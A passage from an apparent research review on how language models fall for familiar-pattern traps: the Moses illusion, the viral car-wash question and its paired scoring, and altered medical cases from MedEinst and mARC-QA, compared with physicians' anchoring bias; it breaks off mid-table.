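People make a similar mistake with questions. Most people answer "two" if someone asks how many of each animal Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson published the first experiment on this in 1981. They warned people that some of the questions might be wrong, then included four with a false name. According to Speckmann and Unkelbach's review in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020), people answered these four questions as if the names were correct 52.3% of the time, even though they had the relevant knowledge. When people instead judged statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", the rate fell to 26.5%. The mistake disappeared when "Nixon" replaced "Moses".

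The usual explanation is partial matching. People compare a question with what they remember only closely enough to find the answer. *The Moses illusion* describes a quick comparison, followed by a careful inspection only if the comparison flags a mismatch. Moses passes the quick comparison because he resembles Noah, as both are Old Testament figures to whom God gave commands connected with water. Nixon doesn't resemble Noah, so his name triggers the careful inspection.

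Experiments suggest that people often miss the wrong name, rather than noticing it and politely answering the question the experimenter must have meant. In 1991, Reder and Kusbit told some people to ignore small distortions and others to point them out. Noticing a distortion and then ignoring it should take extra work, but the people told to ignore distortions were faster and more accurate. Speckmann and Unkelbach later gave people a multiple-choice option stating that the question couldn't be answered in its present form. People still gave the Moses answer to 53% of the distorted questions, and to 52% counting only questions for which they could supply the right name. In another experiment, students gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 for each wrong one. Their rate of Moses answers was 40%, compared with 48% for students with no money at stake.

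Such questions also misled early language models. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) includes a question about who designed the Sagrada Familia "located in Madrid" (it is in Barcelona), and one version of GPT-3 missed the error 72% of the time. The smallest models were rarely misled, because they mostly couldn't interpret the question or couldn't recall the answer. They resemble the models that recalled few riddles, since a familiar answer can mislead only a solver that has learned it.

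### Moses or the water jars

The Moses illusion resembles the riddle errors more closely than Einstellung does in several ways. It needs no practice during the session, only one question that sounds familiar. The solver retrieves a finished answer, whereas Luchins's students applied a method to new numbers. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) notes that people who fall for the illusion often remember the question afterwards with Noah's name in it, which suggests that they never took in the change. There is also a parallel to the memorisation test. In *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, a font that was hard to read led to fewer errors on distorted questions but more on intact ones, because people relied less on their first association.

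*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses the comparison to defend models against the charge that they cannot reason. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash, and a surgeon then refuses to operate because "that boy is my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave that answer even when an altered version said that the mother had died. The paper attributes this to the question calling up a learned answer too quickly, as the mention of the Ark does in people. It fairly argues that one such error doesn't prove models can't reason, since nobody draws that conclusion about people from the Moses illusion.

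Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, extend the comparison to factual errors in general. They call a confident wrong answer a semantic illusion if the model gets the question right under some equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting, and a confabulation if it never does. The distinction is useful because semantic illusions were much easier to correct. But a single correct answer is enough to classify an error as an illusion, so a lucky guess could hide the fact that the model lacks the knowledge.

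Trick-free riddles differ from the Moses illusion in three ways. Studies reviewed by Speckmann and Unkelbach found that expertise in a subject weakens the illusion, whereas models did worse on the trick-free versions of riddles they knew better. The edits to riddles are also often bigger. Replacing Noah with Moses is easy to miss, but giving a riddle's subject a mouth when the original had none reverses the clue. Finally, a distorted question has no correct answer, so the solver must reject it, whereas a trick-free riddle has an easy answer, as the extinction problem does.

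Büttner argues that the two human errors are related. A Moses question looks like every other trivia question, so people do what has always worked and retrieve an answer, just as Luchins's students kept using the formula. On this view, the Moses illusion is a mental set about what kind of task a question poses. This explanation fits a model that treats anything shaped like a riddle as a request for a trick. It fits less well when a model carries an old method through a long calculation with new numbers, as o1 did with the chameleons. Luchins's water jars remain the closer parallel for that error.

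The two accounts also differ on how extra reasoning should affect the errors. If the riddle errors are quick slips like the Moses illusion, most of them should disappear when a model reasons before it answers. Fascendini and colleagues did not test this. Qwen3-32B's results on ReasoningTrap give some reason for doubt, since its accuracy on altered problems fell as it was allowed to reason for longer.

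## The car-wash question and paired scoring

The Moses illusion depends on a story that people already know, but in February 2026 a question with no famous original began to mislead language models just as reliably. Someone who wants to wash their car asks, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to a Mastodon post by a user named Kévin, who had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four recommended walking.

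Four days after the post, the software company Opper published a larger test. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 models chose to drive on a single attempt. When each model answered ten more times, five were right every time and 33 were never right. Ten thousand people answered the same question on a rating platform by choosing one of two buttons, and 71.5% chose to drive.

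Some correct answers were not based on the need to have the car at the car wash. Perplexity's Sonar model answered on its first attempt that the user should drive. Its argument was that walking burns calories, and that growing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. On the next ten attempts, it gave the same argument but concluded that the user should walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into the car wash, but still recommended walking.

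### A cue and an unstated requirement

Unlike an altered puzzle, the car-wash question had no stored solution when it first spread, and its wrong answer is a single word with no steps to recite. The short distance suggests walking, which is good advice for most nearby errands. The requirement that should override this cue, that the car has to be at the car wash, is not stated in the question, whereas the decisive condition in the infertile rabbits puzzle is in the text.

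The error still resembles mental set, since a rule that usually works keeps the model from reaching the correct answer. But the rule is a general habit rather than a particular solution, so changing the setting and vocabulary would not remove it. A more useful control keeps the short distance but removes the need to bring the car. If the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, walking is fine, and a model that takes the car into account should change its answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built three tests around this comparison in *The Model Says Walk*.

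### From 10 metres to 100 kilometres

They began with seven open-weight models, because anyone who runs such a model can read off the probability it gives to each possible next word. They asked a question, added "Final:" and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive":

s = ln(P(walk) / P(drive))

A score of 0 means the two words are equally likely. A score of 2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive", and a negative score means "drive" is more likely. The researchers set the car wash at 14 distances from 10 m to 100 km, then did the same with a coffee shop, where the user doesn't need the car for the errand itself.

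The car-wash score fell as the distance grew, following much the same curve as the coffee-shop score. If the requirement had determined the answer, the car-wash score would have been negative at every distance.

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average difference | First favours driving for coffee | First favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
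| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | −7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | −2.0 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

Changing the errand from getting coffee to washing the car moved every model towards driving, so the need to bring the car had some influence. In six of the seven models, that influence was too weak to outweigh a short distance. Qwen3-32B still preferred to walk when the car wash was 1 km away. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, did not treat the requirement as decisive either. It barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 m away, so a shift about as large as Qwen3.5-27B's was enough to make it favour driving.

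Li and colleagues stress that the two curves correlated at 0.80 or higher in every model. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two curves that fall steadily will correlate strongly. The shift also varies with distance. In Qwen3-8B, it is 8.8 at 10 m, nearly twice its average. There is firmer evidence that the car-wash answer depended on distance.

The sweep also didn't let the models reason before answering. GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to a coffee shop 100 km away, so the scores probably capture a first inclination rather than a considered answer. They don't predict written answers well. GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that passed the sweep, chose to drive only once in ten attempts in Wunderlich's test.

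A graded influence can still produce reliable answers if it is strong enough. In another sweep, Li and colleagues varied the price charged by a cheaper business that couldn't provide the service the user needed. The price affected the scores again, but five of the six models made the right choice at every price.

### Why presence is the hardest requirement

The second test has 500 prompts, which 14 models answered ten times each. Li and colleagues sorted the unstated requirements into five families. *Presence* means an object, like the car, must be at the destination. *Capability* means the chosen method must be able to do the job, which rules out carrying a sofa on foot. *Validity* covers broken preconditions, such as driving on a flat tyre. *Scope* concerns what a business offers, and *procedural* requirements concern necessary steps and opening times.

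The models were right 84.2% of the time on the 142 basic prompts where a requirement applied. Accuracy was 61.5% for the presence family and 82% to 93% for the others. Presence was the hardest family for 12 of the 14 models, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 32% on it.

The test does not isolate what makes the presence prompts hard, but the cue seems to be part of it. Nineteen scenarios came in three versions that varied the strength of the cue. The car wash, for example, was 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Accuracy rose from 70% to 76% to 84% as the cue weakened. Nearness was also the hardest of the four kinds of cue, and the presence prompts used only nearness or speed, so some of their difficulty may come from those cues.

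Another likely reason is that nothing in the question draws attention to the obstacle. It describes an ordinary trip to the car wash, with no detail like a flat tyre or a sofa to suggest trouble. Wu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their impossible requests. Most models did worst when a tool lacked a property it needed, as with the slotted spoon, because nothing in the request indicated what was missing. GPT-5.5 was an exception and did best on these.

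Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, found the same weakness using a set of 100 brainteasers. One asks whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street, and another asks whether to walk or sail to a dock that will repair the user's boat. Eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 40% on the category that includes these questions. It tied for the hardest of 20 categories, but each has only five questions, so the exact figure is uncertain. Extended thinking raised overall scores by about 3 points in the two models that Tang tested with and without it.

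### Scoring both versions

On questions like these, a model that always picks the more demanding option, such as driving, can score as well as one that notices the requirement. To separate the two, Li and colleagues built a third test, CORE-100, from 100 pairs of questions. In one pair, the first question involves a couch that is too heavy to carry, and the second replaces it with a lamp. The two questions in each pair differ in length by at most two words.

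Five people judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios. A pair could enter the test only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in each version. The car-wash scenario from the 500-prompt test was a candidate, but it failed these checks even after a rewrite.

Let pA be the share of attempts in which a model chooses the demanding option when the requirement applies, and pR the share in which it does so when the requirement is absent. *Selectivity* is the difference:

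S = pA − pR

A model that always changes its answer correctly has a selectivity of 1. A model that ignores the requirement has a selectivity of 0, whichever option it favours. Balanced accuracy puts the same information on an accuracy scale, by averaging the share of right answers to the two versions:

B = (pA + (1 − pR)) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

One-sided accuracy uses only the questions where the requirement applies, so it equals pA. Its bias is the amount by which it exceeds balanced accuracy:

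pA − B = pA − (pA + 1 − pR) / 2 = (pR − (1 − pA)) / 2

Here pR is the over-application rate, or how often the model acts on a requirement that is no longer there, and 1 − pA is the miss rate. The bias is therefore (over-application rate − miss rate) / 2, so one-sided accuracy is too high for any model that over-applies requirements more often than it misses them.

Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the demanding option when it was needed, but also chose it in 18% of attempts when it wasn't. Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.91. Its one-sided accuracy is perfect, which is (0.18 − 0) / 2 = 0.09 higher than its balanced accuracy. A model that always chose the demanding option would also have perfect one-sided accuracy, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.50.

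### How the ranking changed

| Model | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
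| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

All ten models over-applied requirements more often than they missed them, so one-sided accuracy overstated how well they performed. Under balanced accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 drops from first place to fourth and GPT-5.4 from seventh to ninth, while DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second. The order of the top five models is uncertain because their error ranges overlap.

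Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. The human figure is probably too high, though, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the pairs and dropped questions on which people disagreed.

Balanced accuracy also gives equal weight to two mistakes with unequal consequences. Someone who drives to buy the gift card still gets it, much as the long formula still solves Luchins's critical problems, but someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car. A user might reasonably prefer a model that errs towards driving. That preference justifies weighting the two errors differently, but not using a one-sided score, which ignores over-application altogether.

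Misses were again concentrated in the presence family. Across all models, pA was 0.73 for presence and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the other families, while over-application was about equally common in all five families. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never missed a presence requirement, but GPT-5.4 met it in only 47% of attempts and Llama 4 Scout in 28%. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

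### Prompts that seemed to help

In Jo's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the car-wash question 20 times under each of six prompts. With no added instructions, it never gave the right answer, which is to drive. It answered correctly 17 times when a prompt asked it to set out the situation, task, action and result, a format called STAR that people use to prepare for job interviews. When a prompt gave facts about the user's car, including that it was parked in the driveway, the model answered correctly only six times.

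The model's wording suggests how STAR helped. In all 17 successes, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task in terms of the person. Writing down the goal seems to have put the unstated requirement into the text, where it could guide the rest of the answer.

But Jo asked only the version of the question where driving is the right answer, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving for every errand would have done equally well.

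Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, using both versions of their pairs. One prompt told the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and the third to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model gave a statistically reliable gain in selectivity. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its selectivity by a small amount, 0.04.

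Listing the conditions had looked much better on the 500-prompt test, where it raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the pairs, it left GPT-5.4's misses almost unchanged and increased over-application by 5 points. With the conditions listed, Llama 4 Scout's score on the prompts where a requirement applied fell from 66.9% to 57.0%, but improvement on the versions without the requirement hid this decline by raising its overall score on the 500 prompts from 51.2% to 57.8%.

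A fourth prompt told models to imagine that the most noticeable resource or place was unavailable. It increased DeepSeek R1's over-application by 31 points without reducing its misses.

The evidence against these prompts is slightly weaker than it looks. On the 500 prompts, GPT-5.4 improved both where a requirement applied (from 71.8% to 82.4%) and where it was absent (from 58.9% to 70.9%), so scoring both versions doesn't explain why its gain disappeared on the pairs. The format may have contributed, because models had to put their answer to each pair question on the first line. A model that did no private reasoning had to answer before it could follow an instruction to think or list conditions.

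Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), suggests how much this order can matter. With the short STAR prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly chose to drive in all 100 attempts. Jo then put the same STAR instructions inside an interview-coaching product's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long and also told the model to lead with specifics. The model then chose correctly in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and six of 20 with another. In a separate trial, the model began its response with "Short answer: Walk", worked out that the car had to be there, and ended by telling the user to drive.

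Neither study is conclusive. Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the newer model might have answered correctly anyway. The long prompt also differed from the short one in many ways besides the order of answer and reasoning. That order can't fully explain the results on the pairs either. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B both reason before they answer, yet breaking down the goal made DeepSeek R1 slightly more selective and GPT-OSS-120B slightly less selective.

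### A grader told about the requirement

Scoring both versions also requires a grader that judges each one separately. Li and colleagues first used a simple program to identify the choice made in each of 480 responses, then had GPT-5.4 grade them. When GPT-5.4 saw only the question, the correct answer and the response, it agreed with the program every time.

The researchers then also gave the grader a description of the requirement, such as "drive-through requires a vehicle", and used the same description for both versions of a pair. The grader still correctly graded all 360 responses where the requirement applied. Where the requirement was absent, 96 of the 120 responses were correct, but the grader marked 95 of those 96 as wrong.

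The true rate of over-application in those 120 responses was 24/120, or 20%, but the grader's marks implied a rate of 119/120, or 99%. A researcher who relied on those marks would have found a severe bias in the tested models, when most of the apparent bias came from the grader's errors. The error is easy to make because the description of what a question tests seems to apply to both of its versions.

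### Does the model know the requirement?

Wu and colleagues argue that models have learned the relevant facts but that the details of a request suppress them. Models failed more often when a request contained more irrelevant numbers. The researchers also revisited cases where four models had recognised that a request was impossible but carried it out anyway. Each model gave a sound refusal more than 90% of the time when the researchers pointed out the problem or asked about the underlying fact by itself.

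This shows that a model can identify an obstacle and still ignore it, like the students who saw the triangle and kept clicking the squares. But the models had already mentioned the obstacle in these cases, so the result provides little evidence about requests they carried out without detecting a problem. Wu and colleagues also report that prompts to check feasibility helped substantially. But every request in their test was impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have received full marks.

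Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) provide more direct evidence in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell whether a requirement applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then copied internal activity from a prompt that stated the requirement into one that did not. This multiplied Qwen3-14B's odds of choosing the right answer over the tempting one by about 600 but hardly affected GPT-OSS-20B. The information was apparently available in both models, though the probe may have detected another consistent difference between the two kinds of prompt.

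The same paper reports a large effect of thinking. With thinking turned on, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models got at most 22% of the questions without a requirement right. In CORE-100, Claude Opus 4.6 got 82% of such questions right. A grader told about the requirement would also produce a drop of that size, so the result needs a check with a neutral grader before anyone attributes it to thinking.

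### After the question became famous

Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, says in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* that models no longer get the question wrong, because it is on Reddit and "It's been learned." Yet in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll available by June 2026, 36 of 49 models still chose walking. The two can be reconciled, because a model whose training ended before February 2026 can't have learned the answer from the online discussion.

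Results for newer models are scarce. Claude Opus 4.8 chose to drive in a separate Opper poll and explained that the car had to be there, but that was a single attempt. No published results appear to exist for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. A model with web access might also look up the answer. For this reason, *The Carwash Test*, a series of trials from March to May 2026, told Microsoft's Copilot to ignore web search.

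A right answer to the original question is now weak evidence of reasoning, but its variants have become more informative. The original now has a stored answer, "drive", so the gift-card version has become an altered form of a familiar puzzle. A model that has memorised the answer may tell the user to drive in the gift-card version too, but still recommend walking to the tyre shop or the rental agency. If the memorised answer spreads to both versions of the car-wash question, pA and pR rise together and selectivity stays the same.

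## Altered clinical cases

In a standard medical ethics case, a child needs a blood transfusion to survive and the parents refuse it on religious grounds. The usual answer is to override the refusal. In *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025), Shelly Soffer and colleagues altered the case so that the parents had already agreed to the transfusion. Many models still recommended overriding the parents, according to Mount Sinai, the New York health system where some of the researchers work.

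The same study tested several commercially available models on an altered surgeon riddle. The original riddle works because many people don't think of a surgeon as a woman. In the altered version, the surgeon is explicitly the boy's father, yet some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother. In an early round of tests, the prompt also gave the mother's job as social worker. OpenAI's o1, tested in that round, detected the changes in only a few of the scenarios.

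A model might answer "mother" to the surgeon riddle even if it had never memorised the riddle, because developers train models to avoid sexist assumptions. The transfusion case has no similar alternative explanation. The text says that the parents consent, so a hospital that followed the model's advice would be trying to override a refusal that never happened.

### One changed line in a patient's history

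Diagnosis is harder to test this way because a changed symptom rarely settles a case as firmly as a parent's consent does. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The cases in each pair differ in a key piece of evidence, so they point to different diseases.

One pair describes a 22-year-old smoker with sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. A family member has had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In the first version, the patient has had one too, and the correct diagnosis is another pneumothorax. In the altered version, he has had a deep vein thrombosis instead. This is a blood clot, usually in the leg, that can break loose and block an artery in the lungs, so the correct diagnosis becomes pulmonary embolism. Everything else stays the same, including the family history.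 A model that Chen and colleagues used for comparison diagnosed pneumothorax both times.

The cases come from DDXPlus, a public collection of simulated patients that lists each patient's possible diagnoses and their probabilities. Chen and colleagues kept only patients for whom the correct diagnosis and its closest competitor had probabilities within 0.5% of each other. A language model rewrote each record as a first-person account. The model then picked the phrase that best supported the original diagnosis over its competitor and chose a replacement of similar clinical weight from the competitor's list of typical evidence. It rewrote only the sentence that contained the phrase.

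GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the altered cases. A pair stayed in the test if at least two of the three models agreed that the evidence supported the new diagnosis. Four physicians also checked whether 1,500 of the pairs were plausible, correctly diagnosed and only slightly edited, among other criteria, and 96.1% met all of them. The physicians did not try to diagnose the cases themselves, so MedEinst has no human score to compare with the models' scores.

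### How often models keep the first diagnosis

Chen and colleagues count an Einstellung error when a model diagnoses the first version correctly and then gives the same diagnosis for the altered one. Their main measure, the bias trap rate, is

R = (pairs with an Einstellung error) / (pairs with the first version correct)

They also report the share of all pairs in which the model gets both versions right, a form of paired scoring.

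| Model | First version correct | Both versions correct | Bias trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 47.8% | 12.5% | 47.1% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 7.2% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1% | 11.3% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 40.9% | 11.7% | 53.9% |
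| Qwen3-235B | 40.5% | 11.4% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |

GPT-5 diagnosed the first version correctly in about 54 of every 100 pairs. When the evidence changed, it kept the old diagnosis in 28 of those pairs, switched to the correct one in 16 and named a third disease in 10.

A trap rate of about 50% does not by itself show that a model is drawn to the old diagnosis. A solver that narrowed every case to the two competing diseases and then flipped a coin would get half of the first versions right and keep the old diagnosis in half of those, so its trap rate would also be 50%. Better evidence of a pull is that models kept the old diagnosis more often than they switched to the new one, 1.8 times as often for GPT-5 and three times as often for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

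Even that lean could reflect a fixed bias toward one diagnosis. A model that always chooses pneumothorax over embolism would get the first version of the young man's case right and the second wrong, regardless of its training data. Comparing pairs altered from pneumothorax to embolism with pairs altered the other way would expose such a bias.

The best of these models failed nearly half of the original versions of the cases, which were supposed to be straightforward. By contrast, the chess experts who missed the short mate all found it in the control position. Some of the models' errors on the altered cases must therefore be ordinary diagnostic mistakes, and the trap rate excludes only some of these.

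The table only weakly supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models have stronger expectations and so are more easily trapped. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have high trap rates, but GPT-5 also got both versions right more often than any other model in the table, and the smallest Qwen3 model had a higher trap rate than the two larger ones. Chen and colleagues also report no meaningful correlation between size and robustness. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

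### Unmentioned, unweighed or explained away

To see where the reasoning failed, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the errors of three models, GPT-5 among them, by how each model handled the key evidence. Human experts checked a subset of the labels and largely agreed with them.

In "blindness", the model never mentions the evidence. For the young man, its reasoning would cover the chest pain, smoking and family history but omit the clot. In "underthinking", the model mentions the evidence without working out what follows from it. It might list the clot among past illnesses and then choose pneumothorax because a young man with sudden chest pain fits the usual picture. In "overthinking", the model identifies the conflict but invents a reason to dismiss the evidence, for instance that the clot must have dissolved long ago and cannot be related to the pain.

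For GPT-5, the shares were about 35% blindness, 43% underthinking and 22% overthinking. The paper describes the last two as shares of the cases where GPT-5 acknowledged the evidence, but the three figures add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all its errors. If so, GPT-5 mentioned the decisive fact in almost two-thirds of its failures.

Blindness resembles the chess players' neglect of squares unrelated to their first idea, though GPT-5 may have considered a fact that it didn't write down. There is also no label for a model that treats the new evidence as a clerical mistake, so such a case would presumably count as overthinking.

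### A remedy and what it improved

*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes how doctors learn to guard against fixing on a diagnosis by asking how it would change if a key finding were absent or different. Chen and colleagues built a similar check into ECR-Agent, a program that guides a language model through a diagnosis in fixed steps.

The model first names five candidate diseases. Separately, it lists the patient's findings without reference to any diagnosis, and marks each one as present, absent or not mentioned. This is meant to stop it from overlooking the clot. The program then searches medical databases for findings that distinguish the candidates. Next it works backwards, asking what else the patient should have if a given disease were the right one. Each candidate d gets a score:

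S(d) = w₁ × (matching findings) − w₂ × (conflicting findings) − w₃ × (expected findings that are missing)

The w's are weights that the researchers set. The model makes its final choice using this score, its first impression and similar cases from memory. To build that memory, they ran the program on 853 training cases, and GPT-5 corrected it for up to three rounds per case.

| System (all using Qwen3-32B) | First version correct | Both versions correct | Bias trap rate |
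|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |
| With the reasoning steps | 55.5% | 19.9% | 38.3% |
| With the steps and the memory | 69.5% | 24.2% | 33.8% |

The share of pairs with both versions correct doubled, but most of this came from better diagnosis in general. When the model alone got the first version right, it also got the altered one right 29% of the time (11.9/40.3). With the full program, that figure was only 35%. The reasoning steps had already raised it to 36%, so the memory added nothing. The program still kept the old diagnosis in a third of the cases where that error was possible.

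Its reasoning about the young man is also weak. It reached embolism partly by treating his old clot as ruling out pneumothorax, but people who have had clots can also have collapsed lungs. It counted the lack of a scan showing pneumothorax against that diagnosis, although no scan showed an embolism either.

Two other systems, in which several copies of a model discuss each case, got both versions right less often (10.3% and 8.1%) than Qwen3-32B alone. Chen and colleagues blame a false consensus that strengthens the first impression. But the two systems' trap rates (40.3% and 41.7%) were slightly lower than the single model's, so the drop in their basic accuracy is a simpler explanation.

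### When the common diagnosis is the right bet

Doctors are taught to think of common diseases first, and a model that does the same will usually be right. If a patient looks like a typical case of a common illness apart from one odd detail, that illness may still be the best diagnosis. So some apparent Einstellung errors could be sound judgements that the answer key marks as wrong.

Whether a model is wrong to keep the original diagnosis depends on the strength of the new evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everything about the young man except his medical history makes pneumothorax ten times as likely as embolism. If a past clot is four times as common in patients with embolism as in patients with pneumothorax, the odds fall from 10 to 1 to 10 to 4. Pneumothorax still has a 71% chance (considering only these two diseases), and a model that keeps that diagnosis is right. If a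 past clot is instead fifty times as common, the odds become 10 to 50, and embolism has an 83% chance. For the test to be fair, the new evidence has to favor the new diagnosis more strongly than the rest of the case favors the old one, preferably by a wide margin.

MedEinst's filter is designed to ensure this. In the first version of the case, pneumothorax and embolism are almost equally likely, even though the patient has had a pneumothorax before. Replacing that fact with one that favours embolism should therefore make embolism the more likely diagnosis, however common pneumothorax is. This answers the objection well, as long as the probabilities in DDXPlus are correct.

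There are signs that it may not. If two diseases were tied, a model could expect to get only about half of the first versions right, yet ECR-Agent got 69.5%. Either the listed probabilities are wrong, or the program learned regularities of the simulated patients from its training cases. The filter also fits badly with the paper's description of the first versions as typical presentations in which the usual expectations favour the correct answer. Nor does it ensure a wide margin between diagnoses. If a case moves from a tie to 55% against 45%, the best diagnosis is new, but a model that keeps the old one has made only a small error.

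The judges' instructions don't solve this problem, because they had to decide only whether the altered case made the new diagnosis "plausible and likely", and two competing diagnoses can both meet that standard. In a stricter check, physicians would read the altered case without the intended answer and estimate the probability of each disease. Only cases in which they clearly favoured the new diagnosis would be kept. In a real emergency department, the young man's doctor would test for both diseases, since a missed embolism can kill.

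A test can also avoid the problem by making the familiar answer impossible. If the parents in a case have agreed to a transfusion, an answer that assumes they refused is wrong, however often other parents refuse.

### Patients without a brain

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, an earlier test of 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Some of its questions use the same approach. One describes a patient on a blood thinner, which in exam questions often leads to bleeding in the brain. But this patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. GPT-4o still answered that one was possible, citing an abnormal recording of the patient's brain activity.

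Other questions include a test result near the usual cut-off for treatment and a reason the cut-off doesn't apply. In 53 of the 100 questions, one option is to seek more information before acting. Three physicians reviewed the questions, and a question was included only if most of them thought a new medical graduate could reasonably be expected to answer it.

Five physicians took the test online with a two-hour limit and averaged 66%. Every model did significantly worse. The best scores were 52% for DeepSeek-R1, 50% for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 48% for o1. Kim and colleagues also repeated each question 15 times with tiny changes to the patient's age. The models often repeated the same wrong answer, so their consistency made them look more certain than their accuracy justified.

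In one of its errors, o1 explained the evidence away. The question involved an untrustworthy blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. Repeating a doubtful reading is normally good practice, and o1 recommended it here, falsely claiming that special cuffs exist for measuring blood pressure on the forehead.

The comparison with physicians shows that the questions are answerable, but it also suggests that different questions were hard for people and for models. Physicians scored 36% on the 20 questions that most of them got wrong and 73% on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on those 20, about the same as on the whole test. If a shared pull towards familiar answers had caused most of the errors, the model should also have scored lower on those questions. With only 20 questions, though, the uncertainty range for the model's score is wide, from 32% to 70%.

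mARC-QA also lacks ordinary versions of its questions. The models may have failed some of them for reasons unrelated to a familiar pattern, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to establish that the test measures the Einstellung effect. Reluctance to hold back is one likely cause. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from ordinary medical exam questions and allowed models to decline to answer. GPT-5.4 chose a wrong option anyway 64% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 81% of the time. A prompt that encouraged caution lowered these rates to 42% and 65%. As with the unsolvable problems in RoR-Bench, this is a general habit of answering, and it could account for some of the errors on questions where the right choice was to find out more.

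### Physicians who fix on a first diagnosis

Doctors have long worried about the same fault in their own reasoning. They call it anchoring when early information keeps too much influence over a diagnosis, and premature closure when they settle on one too soon.

*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) looked for anchoring in 108,019 visits to emergency departments for American veterans. All the patients had heart failure and were short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism. Before the doctor saw the patient, a nurse recorded the reason for the visit, and in 4.1% of cases the note mentioned heart failure as well as the symptom.

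| After adjustment for differences between patients | Note mentions heart failure | Note doesn't mention it |
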